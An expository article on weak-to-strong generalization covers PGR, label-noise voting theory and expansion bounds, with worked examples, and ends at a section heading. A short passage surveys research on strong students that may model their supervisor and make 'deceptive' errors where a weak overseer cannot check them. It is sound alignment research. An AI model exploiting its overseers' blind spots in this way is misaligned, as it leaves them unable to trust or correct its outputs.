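# Where strong students keep their weak supervisors' errors: theories of weak-to-strong generalization

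## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A capable model that learns a task only from a less capable model's answers often becomes more accurate than that model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The less capable model is the supervisor, and the more capable one is the student. Researchers study the effect partly because weak labels are cheap, and partly because people increasingly train AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, such as a program a million lines long. Researchers can measure a version of that problem in the laboratory by having a small model supervise a large one. The student usually corrects some of the supervisor's errors and repeats others, and researchers have proposed several theories to predict which.

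### The experiment

The standard set-up comes from a team at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They started with pretrained language models, which have learned to predict text in general but have had no training on the task in question. First they fine-tuned a small model, meaning that they trained it further on one task, using true labels. This small model then labelled a fresh set of examples, and the team fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels alone. For comparison they also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on true labels, as an estimate of the best the student could do (the "ceiling"). They scored all three models against the truth on held-out examples and summed up the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

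$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

On 22 text-classification datasets, GPT-4 students with a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the weak label raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, by contrast, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, it was usually around 10%. The research group EleutherAI later found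 the effect with open models on 21 datasets, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion.

Later work has narrowed the remaining gap considerably. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students only on the weak labels that a small extra network rated as reliable. In most of their question-answering comparisons, these students performed as well as students trained on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better training methods, and the agents raised the PGR on a chat-preference dataset from 0.23 to 0.97. However, one of the agents' best methods gave no measurable gain when the team tried it at production scale.

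### Why copying would be the expected result

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels rewards the student only for agreeing with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, this should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A student far larger than its supervisor should also have the capacity to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can fit completely random labels with no training errors, and can do the same when only some of the labels are corrupted. EleutherAI draws the slightly odd conclusion that the whole weak-to-strong effect depends on the student not being too good at lowering its training loss.

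A strong student can avoid some of its weak supervisor's errors partly because real training uses limited data and partly because of pretraining. Pretraining gives the student features in which the true task may be easier to express than the supervisor's shortcuts. EleutherAI compares this to a Bayesian prior, because the student starts with a higher prior on the truth even though the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's shortcuts.

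A student can outperform its supervisor without better features, at least in a simple case. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a linear regression in which supervisor and student belong to the same class of models and follow the same rule to full convergence. The student still does better when the number of weak labels lies in a suitable range. With too few labels it gets too little signal, and with too many it picks up the supervisor's noise. The analysis predicts the student's total error, but not which wrong labels it will repeat.

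Students trained on the same weak labels can differ in how many of the supervisor's errors they keep. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which the supervisor labels film or product reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves all others unlabeled. A student that sees only which words occur in a review can reach zero training error by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then repeats every mistake of the rules and cannot classify the reviews they leave unlabeled. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, trained on the same labels, is more accurate than the rules where they apply and does reasonably well where they do not.

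### Labels, coverage and fixed errors

In Lang and colleagues' notation, every input $x$ in the space $\mathcal{X}$ has a true label $y(x)$. The supervisor either gives it a weak label $\tilde{y}(x)$ or abstains, written $\tilde{y}(x)=\varnothing$. The covered set $S$ contains the inputs with a weak label, and the uncovered set $T$ contains the rest. In the review example, $S$ contains the reviews with one of the two words. In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labelled every input, so $T$ was empty.

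The covered set splits again, into the correctly labelled part $S^{\text{good}}$, where $\tilde{y}(x)=y(x)$, and the wrongly labelled part $S^{\text{bad}}$. A review that speaks of "an incredible waste of an evening" belongs to $S^{\text{bad}}$. The weak error rate is the share of covered inputs with a wrong label:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}(S^{\text{bad}} \mid S)$$

$S_i$ is the covered part of class $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weak supervisor's error rate on $S_i$. Lang and colleagues assume $0<\alpha_i<\tfrac12$, so the supervisor is right more often than wrong on every $S_i$. For two labelling functions $f$ and $g$ and a set $U$, $\mathrm{err}(f,g\mid U)$ is the probability that $f$ and $g$ disagree on an input drawn from $U$. Training a student $f$ reduces $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y}\mid S)$, its disagreement with the weak labels, but the goal is a low error against the true labels, $\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid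 S)$ and $\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid T)$.

If a student matches every weak label on $S$, so that $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde{y}\mid S)=0$, then it also has the weak labels' error rate, $\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S)=\alpha$ exactly. The student can correct a wrong label only by disagreeing with it, and each disagreement raises its training error. Any theory of correction therefore has to explain why the student would disagree anyway. The expansion bounds of Lang and colleagues, for instance, rest on cases where fitting the wrong labels would force further mistakes elsewhere.

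The weak label is a function of the input, and this matters more than it may seem to. Much of the theory of noisy labels assumes an outside process that flips a true label with some probability, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box. If the same annotator labelled the item again, the slip would probably disappear. The "incredible" rule gives the same wrong answer to the same review a hundred times out of a hundred, and so does a trained classifier whose weights no longer change. At any single input the chance of a wrong weak label is therefore 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ describes a fraction of inputs, with no coin toss at each of them. (A language model that samples its answers, or a person on a bad day, does add some real randomness. For chess, Burns and colleagues removed it by always taking the supervisor's most likely answer.)

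Wrong labels can therefore come in groups, since every review that uses "incredible" sarcastically gets the same wrong label. A student can learn such an error as a rule and repeat it on inputs it has never seen. Randomly flipped labels contain no such rule. The image networks that fitted purely random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. With ten classes, they were wrong on 90% of those images, the same as guessing. Memorizing a wrong training label is therefore different from repeating the supervisor's mistake on a new input, which is what matters when the student is in use.

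### How many errors remain, and where

Call a wrong student answer an inherited error if it matches the supervisor's wrong label, so that $f(x)=\tilde{y}(x)\neq y(x)$. Call it a new error if the supervisor was right on that input, or if supervisor and student are wrong in different ways. On covered inputs every student error is one or the other:

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S)=\mathbb{P}(f=\tilde{y}\neq y\mid S)+\mathbb{P}(f\neq y,\ f\neq\tilde{y}\mid S)$$

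Errors in $T$ have no weak label to match and need a count of their own.

Accuracy reports only the sum. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and that on 100 covered test inputs the supervisor is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Two students could then come out like this:

| Out of 100 inputs | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 70 | 55 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong (new errors) | 0 | 15 |
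| Supervisor wrong, student right (corrected) | 10 | 25 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong (inherited errors) | 20 | 5 |
| Student accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 90% | 60% |

Both students are right on 80 inputs, so with a ceiling of 90% both have a PGR of 0.5. But someone who has to rely on the supervisor would find 15 of student B's 20 errors by checking the inputs where the student and supervisor disagree, along with 25 correct answers. The same check would find none of student A's errors. If the training inputs are like these test inputs, the training objective also favours student A, because it disagrees with the weak labels on 10 inputs, while student B disagrees with them on 40.

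There are ways to put a number on the overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models with 50% accuracy can fail on completely different inputs, and they build on an older measure called error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For accuracies of 70% and 80%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$. Student A then has $k\approx0.74$, and student B has $k\approx-0.05$, about what chance would give. With more than two possible answers, the measure wrongly counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this in their version, which also uses the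 models' probabilities.

Their experiments suggest that real students both inherit their supervisors' errors and make new ones. They trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 datasets and sorted the test inputs by whether the supervisor was right and whether a copy of the student trained on true labels was right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the true-label copy was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. On a task with two possible answers, the other 28% or so are inherited errors, made on inputs that the same pretrained model can get right when trained on true labels. Where the supervisor was right and the true-label copy was wrong, the student was right only 42.2% of the time, so most of its answers there were new errors.

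Students also gained more on tasks where their errors before training overlapped less with the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between error similarity and gain, but it fell to −0.35 when they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of the raw correlation probably reflects that gap.

The supervisor's own error rate can mislead in the same way. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student's features can represent.

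### Inherited errors without a model of the supervisor

A student that repeats its supervisor's errors may have learned to predict what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a model trained on human labels might learn to predict the human's verdict instead of the truth. They add that their own students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a weak model, whereas future systems will probably have rich representations of human behaviour, which could make imitation more likely than it was in their tests.

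A supervisor model here means an internal variable that represents what the supervisor would say, or what the supervisor can check, and that affects the student's output. Inherited errors alone are not evidence that a student has one. The word-counting student above repeats every mistake of the two rules, but it contains only a weight on "incredible" and a weight on "horrible", neither of which represents a supervisor. It learned to compute the same function as the supervisor by fitting the labels, and nobody could tell it apart, from its answers alone, from a student that first predicts the supervisor's verdict and then outputs it.

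In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong students on a weak supervisor's harmlessness labels alongside a conflicting objective. In almost all of their experiments, the students made some mistakes on cases that the strong model could judge with confidence and the weak one could not, which they call deception. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) count related errors, in which the student is confident and the supervisor is close to undecided. They count these separately from confident mistakes that both models share. Both papers' measures use the models' confidence scores, not a variable inside the student.

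A student's errors could cluster where the supervisor is weak simply because the labels are worst or least informative there, even if the student has no model of the supervisor. It remains an open question whether label fitting alone can explain this clustering, and which of the supervisor's errors will survive training, given the supervisor's labels and the student's features.

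## Why scattered label errors disappear and concentrated ones stay

The simplest theory of which errors survive treats the student as if it were using K-nearest neighbours, a decades-old algorithm that gives each input the majority label among the K most similar training inputs. Such a student corrects a wrong label surrounded by mostly correct ones, but gives the wrong answer where most of the nearby labels are wrong. Neural networks don't explicitly use this algorithm, but when trained on partly wrong labels they often give much the same answers.

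### The chance that the vote goes wrong

Take a task with two possible answers, and an input whose $K$ nearest training inputs all share its true label. Suppose each of their weak labels is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $K$ be odd so that there are no ties. The chance that one particular set of $j$ neighbours has wrong labels while the remaining $K-j$ have right ones is $p^j(1-p)^{K-j}$, and there are $\binom{K}{j}$ such sets. The vote goes wrong whenever $j$ is more than half of $K$, so

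$$P_{\text{wrong}}=\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{K-j}$$

With $K=15$, the majority is wrong when at least eight labels are wrong. At $p=0.2$, an average of three labels are wrong, and the chance of a wrong majority is only about 0.4%. At $p=0.4$ the average is six and the chance is about 21%. At $p=0.8$ the chance is 99.6%. A larger $K$ moves this chance closer to 0 when $p$ is below 0.5 and closer to 1 when $p$ is above 0.5. At $p=0.4$, for example, 101 neighbours reduce it from 21% to about 2%. With $K=1$ the student copies the nearest label, so its error rate is $p$.

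The independence assumption fits poorly when a supervisor's errors are fixed, because such a supervisor is often wrong about whole groups of similar inputs. In the vote, $p$ must then be the share of wrong labels in the particular neighbourhood, which can differ greatly from the overall weak error rate $\alpha$.

### Five groups with the same number of wrong labels

Suppose 500 training inputs belong to one true class and form five tight groups of 100, far enough apart that each input's neighbourhood is its own group. The supervisor gives 100 of the 500 the same wrong label. The student gives every input in a group that group's most common label. Three ways of placing the wrong labels lead to these counts:

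| | Wrong labels in each group | Student errors | Inherited | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Case C | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The supervisor is 80% accurate in each case. In case A, every group has 20 wrong labels and 80 correct ones, so the student follows the majority and gets everything right. In case B, all 100 labels in the first group are wrong, and the student copies them.

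In case C, the student corrects the 20 wrong labels in the last four groups but overrules the 20 correct labels in the first group. It is therefore exactly as accurate as its supervisor, but disagrees with it on 40 inputs. The student's 20 new errors also come from the supervisor's mistakes, even though the supervisor labelled those inputs correctly. Counting only the wrong answers they share would miss these errors. The first group in cases B and C is a dense error region, a neighbourhood where most weak labels are wrong.

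### Evidence from image networks

An early test of the voting picture came from Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*. They first worked out the vote for any number of labels $L$. If $q_j$ is the probability that a neighbour has label $j$, $n_j$ is the number of neighbours that have it, and $i$ is the correct label, then the chance that the correct label comes first is

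$$Q=\sum_{\substack{n_1+\dots+n_L=K\\ n_i>n_j\ \text{for all}\ j\neq i}}\frac{K!}{n_1!\cdots n_L!}\;q_1^{n_1}\cdots q_L^{n_L}$$

For two labels and odd $K$, $1-Q$ is the binary formula above. With more labels, the correct one needs only more votes than any other single label, not a majority, which explains why networks can tolerate large amounts of random error. In flip noise, each class has one wrong label that replaces the right one in a fraction $\gamma$ of cases. The wrong label overtakes the right one at $\gamma=0.5$, and in the experiments the networks withstood this noise until it was near 50%. In uniform noise, a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs get a label drawn at random from all $L$ classes. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.9$, the right label still gets 19% of the votes on average, and each wrong one gets 9%. The networks' accuracy dropped noticeably only as the noise approached 90%.

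*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule for an ideal classifier. If a class's wrong labels are spread evenly over $s$ other classes, the tipping point is $s/(s+1)$, counting only labels that are actually wrong. This is 50% for one other class and 90% for nine.

The networks' output probabilities are more direct evidence for voting. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, gives each class a probability, and Drory and colleagues found that these probabilities roughly matched the mix of training labels around the test image. When they redrew 30% of the labels in a ten-class photo dataset, the formula gave 73% for the correct class and 3% for each of the others, and the softmax outputs were close to that. They also compared the outputs with actual counts of neighbours' labels, but for each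 image they chose whichever $K$ between 10 and 300 gave the best match, which somewhat exaggerates the agreement.

To build concentrated errors, they took a network trained on correct labels and used its second-to-last layer to turn each training image into a vector of 256 numbers. They sorted the vectors within each class into $k$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. They then picked one cluster per class and gave all of its images the same wrong label. An annotator who labels every poodle a cat would make this kind of error. Using ten clusters per class makes about 10% of the labels wrong, and using two makes about half of them wrong. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained with 20% scattered errors stayed near 100% accuracy, while one trained with 20% concentrated errors fell to about 80%. Case B predicts this drop, since the network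 should misclassify only the new images that fall in a mislabelled cluster.

Wrong labels win the local vote only where they outnumber right ones, and errors can depend on the input without being that concentrated. In artificial two-dimensional data, Oyen and colleagues placed wrong labels on the points deepest inside their true class, and a small network trained on the data lost much of its accuracy with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. But on real photos, they chose the wrong labels by visual similarity and trained with four methods designed to cope with noise. At 20% noise, each method's accuracy was within three points of its accuracy when the errors depended only on the class.

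All of these networks learned from scratch, mostly from images, and the researchers added the label errors deliberately. Drory and colleagues also ended training when performance on held-out data stopped improving, because they expected longer training to make the networks memorize wrong labels.

### Voting depends on when training stops

Early stopping is essential for removing scattered errors. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled a random 30% of cats as objects, then trained an image network to tell animals from objects until it fitted every label. By the voting rule, the network should have classified nearly all new cats as animals, since 70% of the training cats were labelled that way. Instead, it classified roughly 30% of them as objects and left other animals largely unaffected, although the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A student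 with $K=1$ behaves the same way, and Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of the result for that algorithm. The effect disappeared when they stopped training early.

A student trained the same way in case A would fit all 100 wrong labels and then misclassify about 20% of new inputs in every group. It would not necessarily misclassify the same inputs as the supervisor.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a result for a setting close to case A. It considers a network with one hidden layer and inputs that form tight clusters, each with a single true label. At most a share $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. If the network is wide enough and $\rho\le\delta/8$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the numbers coding the classes, then after a set number of training steps the network predicts the true label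 for every input in every cluster, including the mislabelled training inputs. With two classes coded as $-1$ and $1$, $\delta$ is 2 and the limit is 25%. Case A, with 20% of labels wrong in each group, is below this limit, but the first group in cases B and C is far above it.

The theorem puts no condition on how the wrong labels within a cluster come about, so it covers a supervisor with fixed errors as well as random flips. It holds because the network can give two nearby inputs different labels only if its weights move far from where they started, which takes many more steps than learning one label for the whole cluster.

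### Evidence from pretrained language models

Students in weak-to-strong experiments start from pretrained models, for which the evidence is more mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, fine-tuned three pretrained language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after randomly flipping some of the training labels. The table compares their accuracy with what a vote of 15 neighbours would achieve if flipped labels were the only source of error.

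| Labels flipped | 15-neighbour vote | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 78.7% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, all three models lost less than four points, so they ignored most of the wrong labels. At higher flip rates, GPT-2's accuracy followed the voting curve fairly closely. Qwen2's did not, and at 40% it was near the 60% the model would get by reproducing the flips at the rate it saw them. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a point or two between these models are meaningless.

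Errors made by a rule do more damage than random ones. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, on news texts. With four classes and 70% of the labels randomly wrong, its accuracy fell by only about 10%. That fits the tipping-point rule, which puts the limit for four classes at 75%. On Hausa news, where simple rules had supplied the labels and about half were wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35%. One rule labeled a text "Africa" if it named an African country or capital, so whole groups of similar texts shared an error.

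*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) reports the same pattern on the same data. Accuracy in Hausa was 82.7% with correct training labels and 47.0% with the rules' labels. In Yorùbá, where a third of the rules' labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 64.7%. These results are not cleanly comparable with those for random errors, because the Hausa and Yorùbá sets have about 2,000 and 1,300 training texts, against 108,000 for the English news, and the languages and classes also differ.

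A fairer comparison keeps the sentences the same and changes only the source of the errors. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) did this in *NoiseBench* for marking names of people, places and organisations in text. They collected labels from experts, crowd workers, databases, rules and the language model GPT-3.5. For each set, they made a second set with artificial errors that confused the same categories at similar rates but in random places. A pretrained student scored 74.4 out of 100 on average with the real errors and 76.9 with the artificial ones. With GPT-3.5's labels, the gap was six points. With the rules' labels, the student scored almost three points higher with the real errors, so real errors are not always more harmful than artificial ones.

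The same study looked at names that were mislabelled in training and appeared again in the test. Students trained on real errors did badly on these names for every source of labels. When there were few artificial errors, students largely ignored them and labelled the names correctly.

### Inconsistent errors take longer to learn

A student cannot use one arbitrary mistake to predict the next, so scattered errors should also take longer to learn than correct labels. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) found a similar difference when language models labelled the grammatical structure of sentences. Zhao split the teacher's labels into a more accurate and a less accurate half and trained a separate student on each. The student with the more accurate half learned to match its labels faster.

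Zhao suspects that the teacher's errors were inconsistent from one sentence to the next, but did not test this separately. Difficult sentences could also produce both effects by causing the teacher to make more errors and slowing the student down. The students were also smaller than their teachers, the reverse of the weak-to-strong setting.

Errors with a pattern do not seem to be slow to learn, which also supports Zhao's explanation. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that their student memorized real errors immediately and artificial ones only later. Zhu and colleagues compared BERT's training loss on right and wrong labels when they stopped training. The loss separated the two well when the errors were random, but much less well when they came from the rules, because BERT then fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates.

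This limits how much it helps to discard the labels that a student is slow to learn. When Zhao kept only the half of the labels that an early student matched best, the final student's score on one dataset rose from 77.2 to 78.1. In case A, such a filter would probably remove many of the 100 wrong labels. In case B, it would not flag the first group's labels, because they all agree. In case C, it would tend to discard the first group's 20 correct labels, because they break the local pattern.

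### How large a neighbourhood is

The counts for the five groups also depend on which labels each majority vote includes. If the vote for each input used 15 random members of its group instead of all 100, case A would leave one or two errors instead of none. If it used all 500 inputs, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones 400 to 100 in every case, and the student would correct every error in case B.

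Something like this larger vote appears in a theory of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. In *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, Jeong and Chung (2024) analyse a classifier on top of fixed features, much like one on top of a frozen pretrained model. They show that each round of training averages the labels of inputs with similar features. A few rounds help, but too many blur the classes together. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on their true classes. This assumption removes the groups within each class, so cases A, B and C become the same problem.

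Real features fall between these extremes. If a student's features separate the first group from the rest, the 100 wrong labels in case B form a dense error region. Otherwise, the student sees them as a 20% minority.

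## How correctly labelled neighbours correct wrong labels

Training rewards a student only for matching labels, but expansion theory explains why the student might behave as if it took a vote among neighbouring inputs. The theory assumes that the student usually gives similar inputs the same label, and that the wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A student that labels those neighbours correctly will then also label some of the wrongly labelled inputs correctly, disagreeing with its supervisor there. Lang and colleagues used this argument to derive an upper limit on the student's error.

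### From two views of a web page to expansion

The idea grew out of co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). Suppose one classifier sorts web pages by topic using only the links that point to them, and a second classifier learns from the first one's labels using only the words on each page. Blum and Mitchell assumed that the links and the words are statistically independent within each topic. Among pages on the same topic, the words then don't help predict which pages the first classifier mislabelled, so the wrong labels act as random noise in the second classifier's training data.

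Take two classes, and let $e$ be the student's true error rate. Student and supervisor disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)=e(1-\alpha)+(1-e)\alpha,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e=\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}$$

If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 26% of them, its true error is 10%. If it disagrees with exactly 20%, it makes no errors. Its disagreement can't fall below 20%, because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes from the words.

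In practice, links and words are rarely independent. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with the weaker assumption that any set of confidently labelled inputs is connected to enough inputs outside the set. But its analysis also assumed that all the confident labels were correct, so it does not cover a weak supervisor's wrong labels.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studies a deep network that learns from an earlier model's labels and is penalized for changing its answer when an input is altered slightly. The analysis assumes that any small set of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its size, with $c>3$, and that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong. The student's error is then at most $2/(c-1)$ times the supervisor's, plus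 a small term for inputs close to another class. This factor is one half at $c=5$ and approaches 1, meaning no improvement, as $c$ falls to 3.

These neighbours are drawn from all the inputs that could occur, most of which the student never sees, whereas the voting picture uses the nearest training examples. Wei and colleagues illustrated the difference with artificial images from a generative network. They searched everything the network could produce and found correctly classified images very close to misclassified ones. The nearest matches in a training set of 100,000 such images were much further away. A real training set may therefore contain no neighbours in this sense, and the theory relies on the student network to extend its answers to the unseen inputs between training examples.

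Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels does not penalize inconsistent answers, but Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to any consistent student, however it was trained.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

A neighbourhood function $\mathcal N$ assigns to each input $x$ a set $\mathcal N(x)$ of inputs that count as similar to it, called its neighbours. If $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ must be a neighbour of $x'$. For text, $\mathcal N(x)$ might contain all fluent paraphrases of $x$, or all texts within some distance of it in a model's representation. The neighbourhood of a set $U$, written $\mathcal N(U)$, contains every neighbour of every member of $U$.

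Robustness measures how consistent a student $f$ is around an input:

$$r(f,x)=\mathbb P\big(f(x')\neq f(x)\,\big|\,x'\in\mathcal N(x)\big)$$

The student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if $r(f,x)\le\eta$. With $\eta=0$ it is adversarially robust, meaning that no neighbour of $x$ changes its answer.

Expansion is a property of the data. For two sets of inputs $A$ and $B$, $(c,q)$-expansion means that every $U\subset B$ with $\mathbb P(U\mid B)>q$ satisfies

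$$\mathbb P(\mathcal N(U)\mid A)>c\,\mathbb P(U\mid B)$$

In the correction theorem, $B$ is $S_i^{\text{good}}$, the correctly labelled inputs of one class, and $A$ is $S_i^{\text{bad}}$, the wrongly labelled ones. If $c=0.5$, the neighbours of any set that makes up 80% of the correctly labelled inputs must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The threshold $q$ exempts small sets, since a few correctly labelled inputs may have no wrongly labelled neighbours.

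Lang and colleagues need expansion only for the sets that a possible student could produce, each consisting of correctly labelled inputs on which that student is both right and robust. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the student's features as well as the supervisor's labels.

### The correction theorem

The theorem treats each class separately, so the index $i$ can be dropped. Let $\bar R$ be the set of inputs at which the student is not adversarially robust. Assume $(c,q)$-expansion with $q<\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$, and a student that disagrees with its label or lacks robustness on a limited share of inputs:

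$$\mathbb P\big(f\neq\tilde y\ \text{or}\ \bar R\,\big|\,S\big)\le\frac{1-\alpha+3c\alpha}{4}$$

Then

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S)\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\mathbb P(\bar R\mid S)+\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)+\alpha\Big(1-\tfrac32c\Big)$$

Without expansion, $c=0$, and for a fully robust student the right-hand side is $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)+\alpha$. This bound holds for any student, since a student can only be wrong where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong. Expansion lowers the bound by $\tfrac32c\alpha$, so a fully robust student is certain to be more accurate than its supervisor if it disagrees with a fraction of less than $\tfrac32c\alpha$ of the labels.

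The first term is the penalty for inconsistency. Its coefficient is 0.25 when a tenth of the labels are wrong and 2 when a third are, and it grows without limit as the fraction of wrong labels, $\alpha$, approaches one half.

The proof is mostly counting. Let $\kappa$ be the share of covered inputs that the student corrects, where the label is wrong and the student is right. Let $\nu$ be the share where the label is right and the student is wrong. The student's disagreement with the labels is at least $\nu+\kappa$, and its true error is $\nu+\alpha-\kappa$. Putting these together gives

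$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S)\le\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)+\alpha-2\kappa$$

with equality when the task has two possible answers. Each correction counts twice because it removes an error and also accounts for a disagreement that might otherwise have been a new error.

It remains to show that $\kappa$ is large. Let $V$ be the set of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is right and robust. By expansion, more than a fraction $c\,\mathbb P(V\mid S^{\text{good}})$ of the wrongly labelled inputs have neighbours in $V$. By robustness, the student gives these inputs the same answer as their neighbours in $V$. The neighbours share a true class, so the answer is correct even though the weak label is wrong. Hence $\kappa\ge c\alpha\,\mathbb P(V\mid S^{\text{good}})$. For a fully robust student, the limit on disagreement ensures that $V$ makes up at least three quarters of $S^{\text{good}}$.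 So $2\kappa\ge\tfrac32c\alpha$, and the bound falls by $\tfrac32c\alpha$.

A student that matches every label cannot satisfy all of this when $c>0$, because it would have to give neighbours different answers. The theory therefore assumes that the student does not fit every training label, and not every account of weak-to-strong generalization makes this assumption.

Lang and colleagues also prove a version that keeps the exact size of $V$ instead of rounding it down to three quarters:

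$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid S)\le\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)+\alpha(1-2c')+2c'\alpha\,\mathbb P(\bar R\mid S)}{1-2c'\alpha},\qquad c'=\frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}$$

When $c=1$ and the student is fully robust, this becomes Blum and Mitchell's formula. The theorem covers their web-page example if two pages count as neighbours whenever they contain the same words, whatever links point to them. A student that sees only the words is then necessarily robust, because it gives neighbouring pages the same label.

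### The bound in the five groups

In the five-group example, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and each input's neighbourhood is the group it belongs to. The student gives all inputs in a group the same label, so it is robust everywhere and the first term of the bound is zero.

In case A, every group has 80 correct and 20 wrong labels. The correctly labelled inputs in one group are a fifth of all correctly labelled inputs, and their neighbours include a fifth of all wrongly labelled inputs. The ratio of these two fractions is 1 for any combination of groups, so $c$ can be any number below 1. In case B, the wrongly labelled inputs make up the whole first group and have no correctly labelled neighbours, so $c=0$.

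Case C has 80 wrong labels in the first group and five in each of the other four. The worst set consists of the 380 correctly labelled inputs in the last four groups. They make up 95% of the correctly labelled inputs, but their neighbours include only 20% of the wrongly labelled inputs, so $c=0.20/0.95\approx0.21$.

| | $c$ | Disagreement with labels | Bound | Tighter bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
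| Case A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Case C | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For case C, the simple bound is $0.08+0.2\,(1-1.5\times0.21)\approx0.22$. The student corrects 20 of the 500 labels, so $\kappa=0.04$, and the counting identity gives the student's exact error as $0.08+0.20-0.08=0.20$. The tighter bound is exact in all three cases. Case A is the only case where either bound guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor.

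### How much inconsistency the theory can allow

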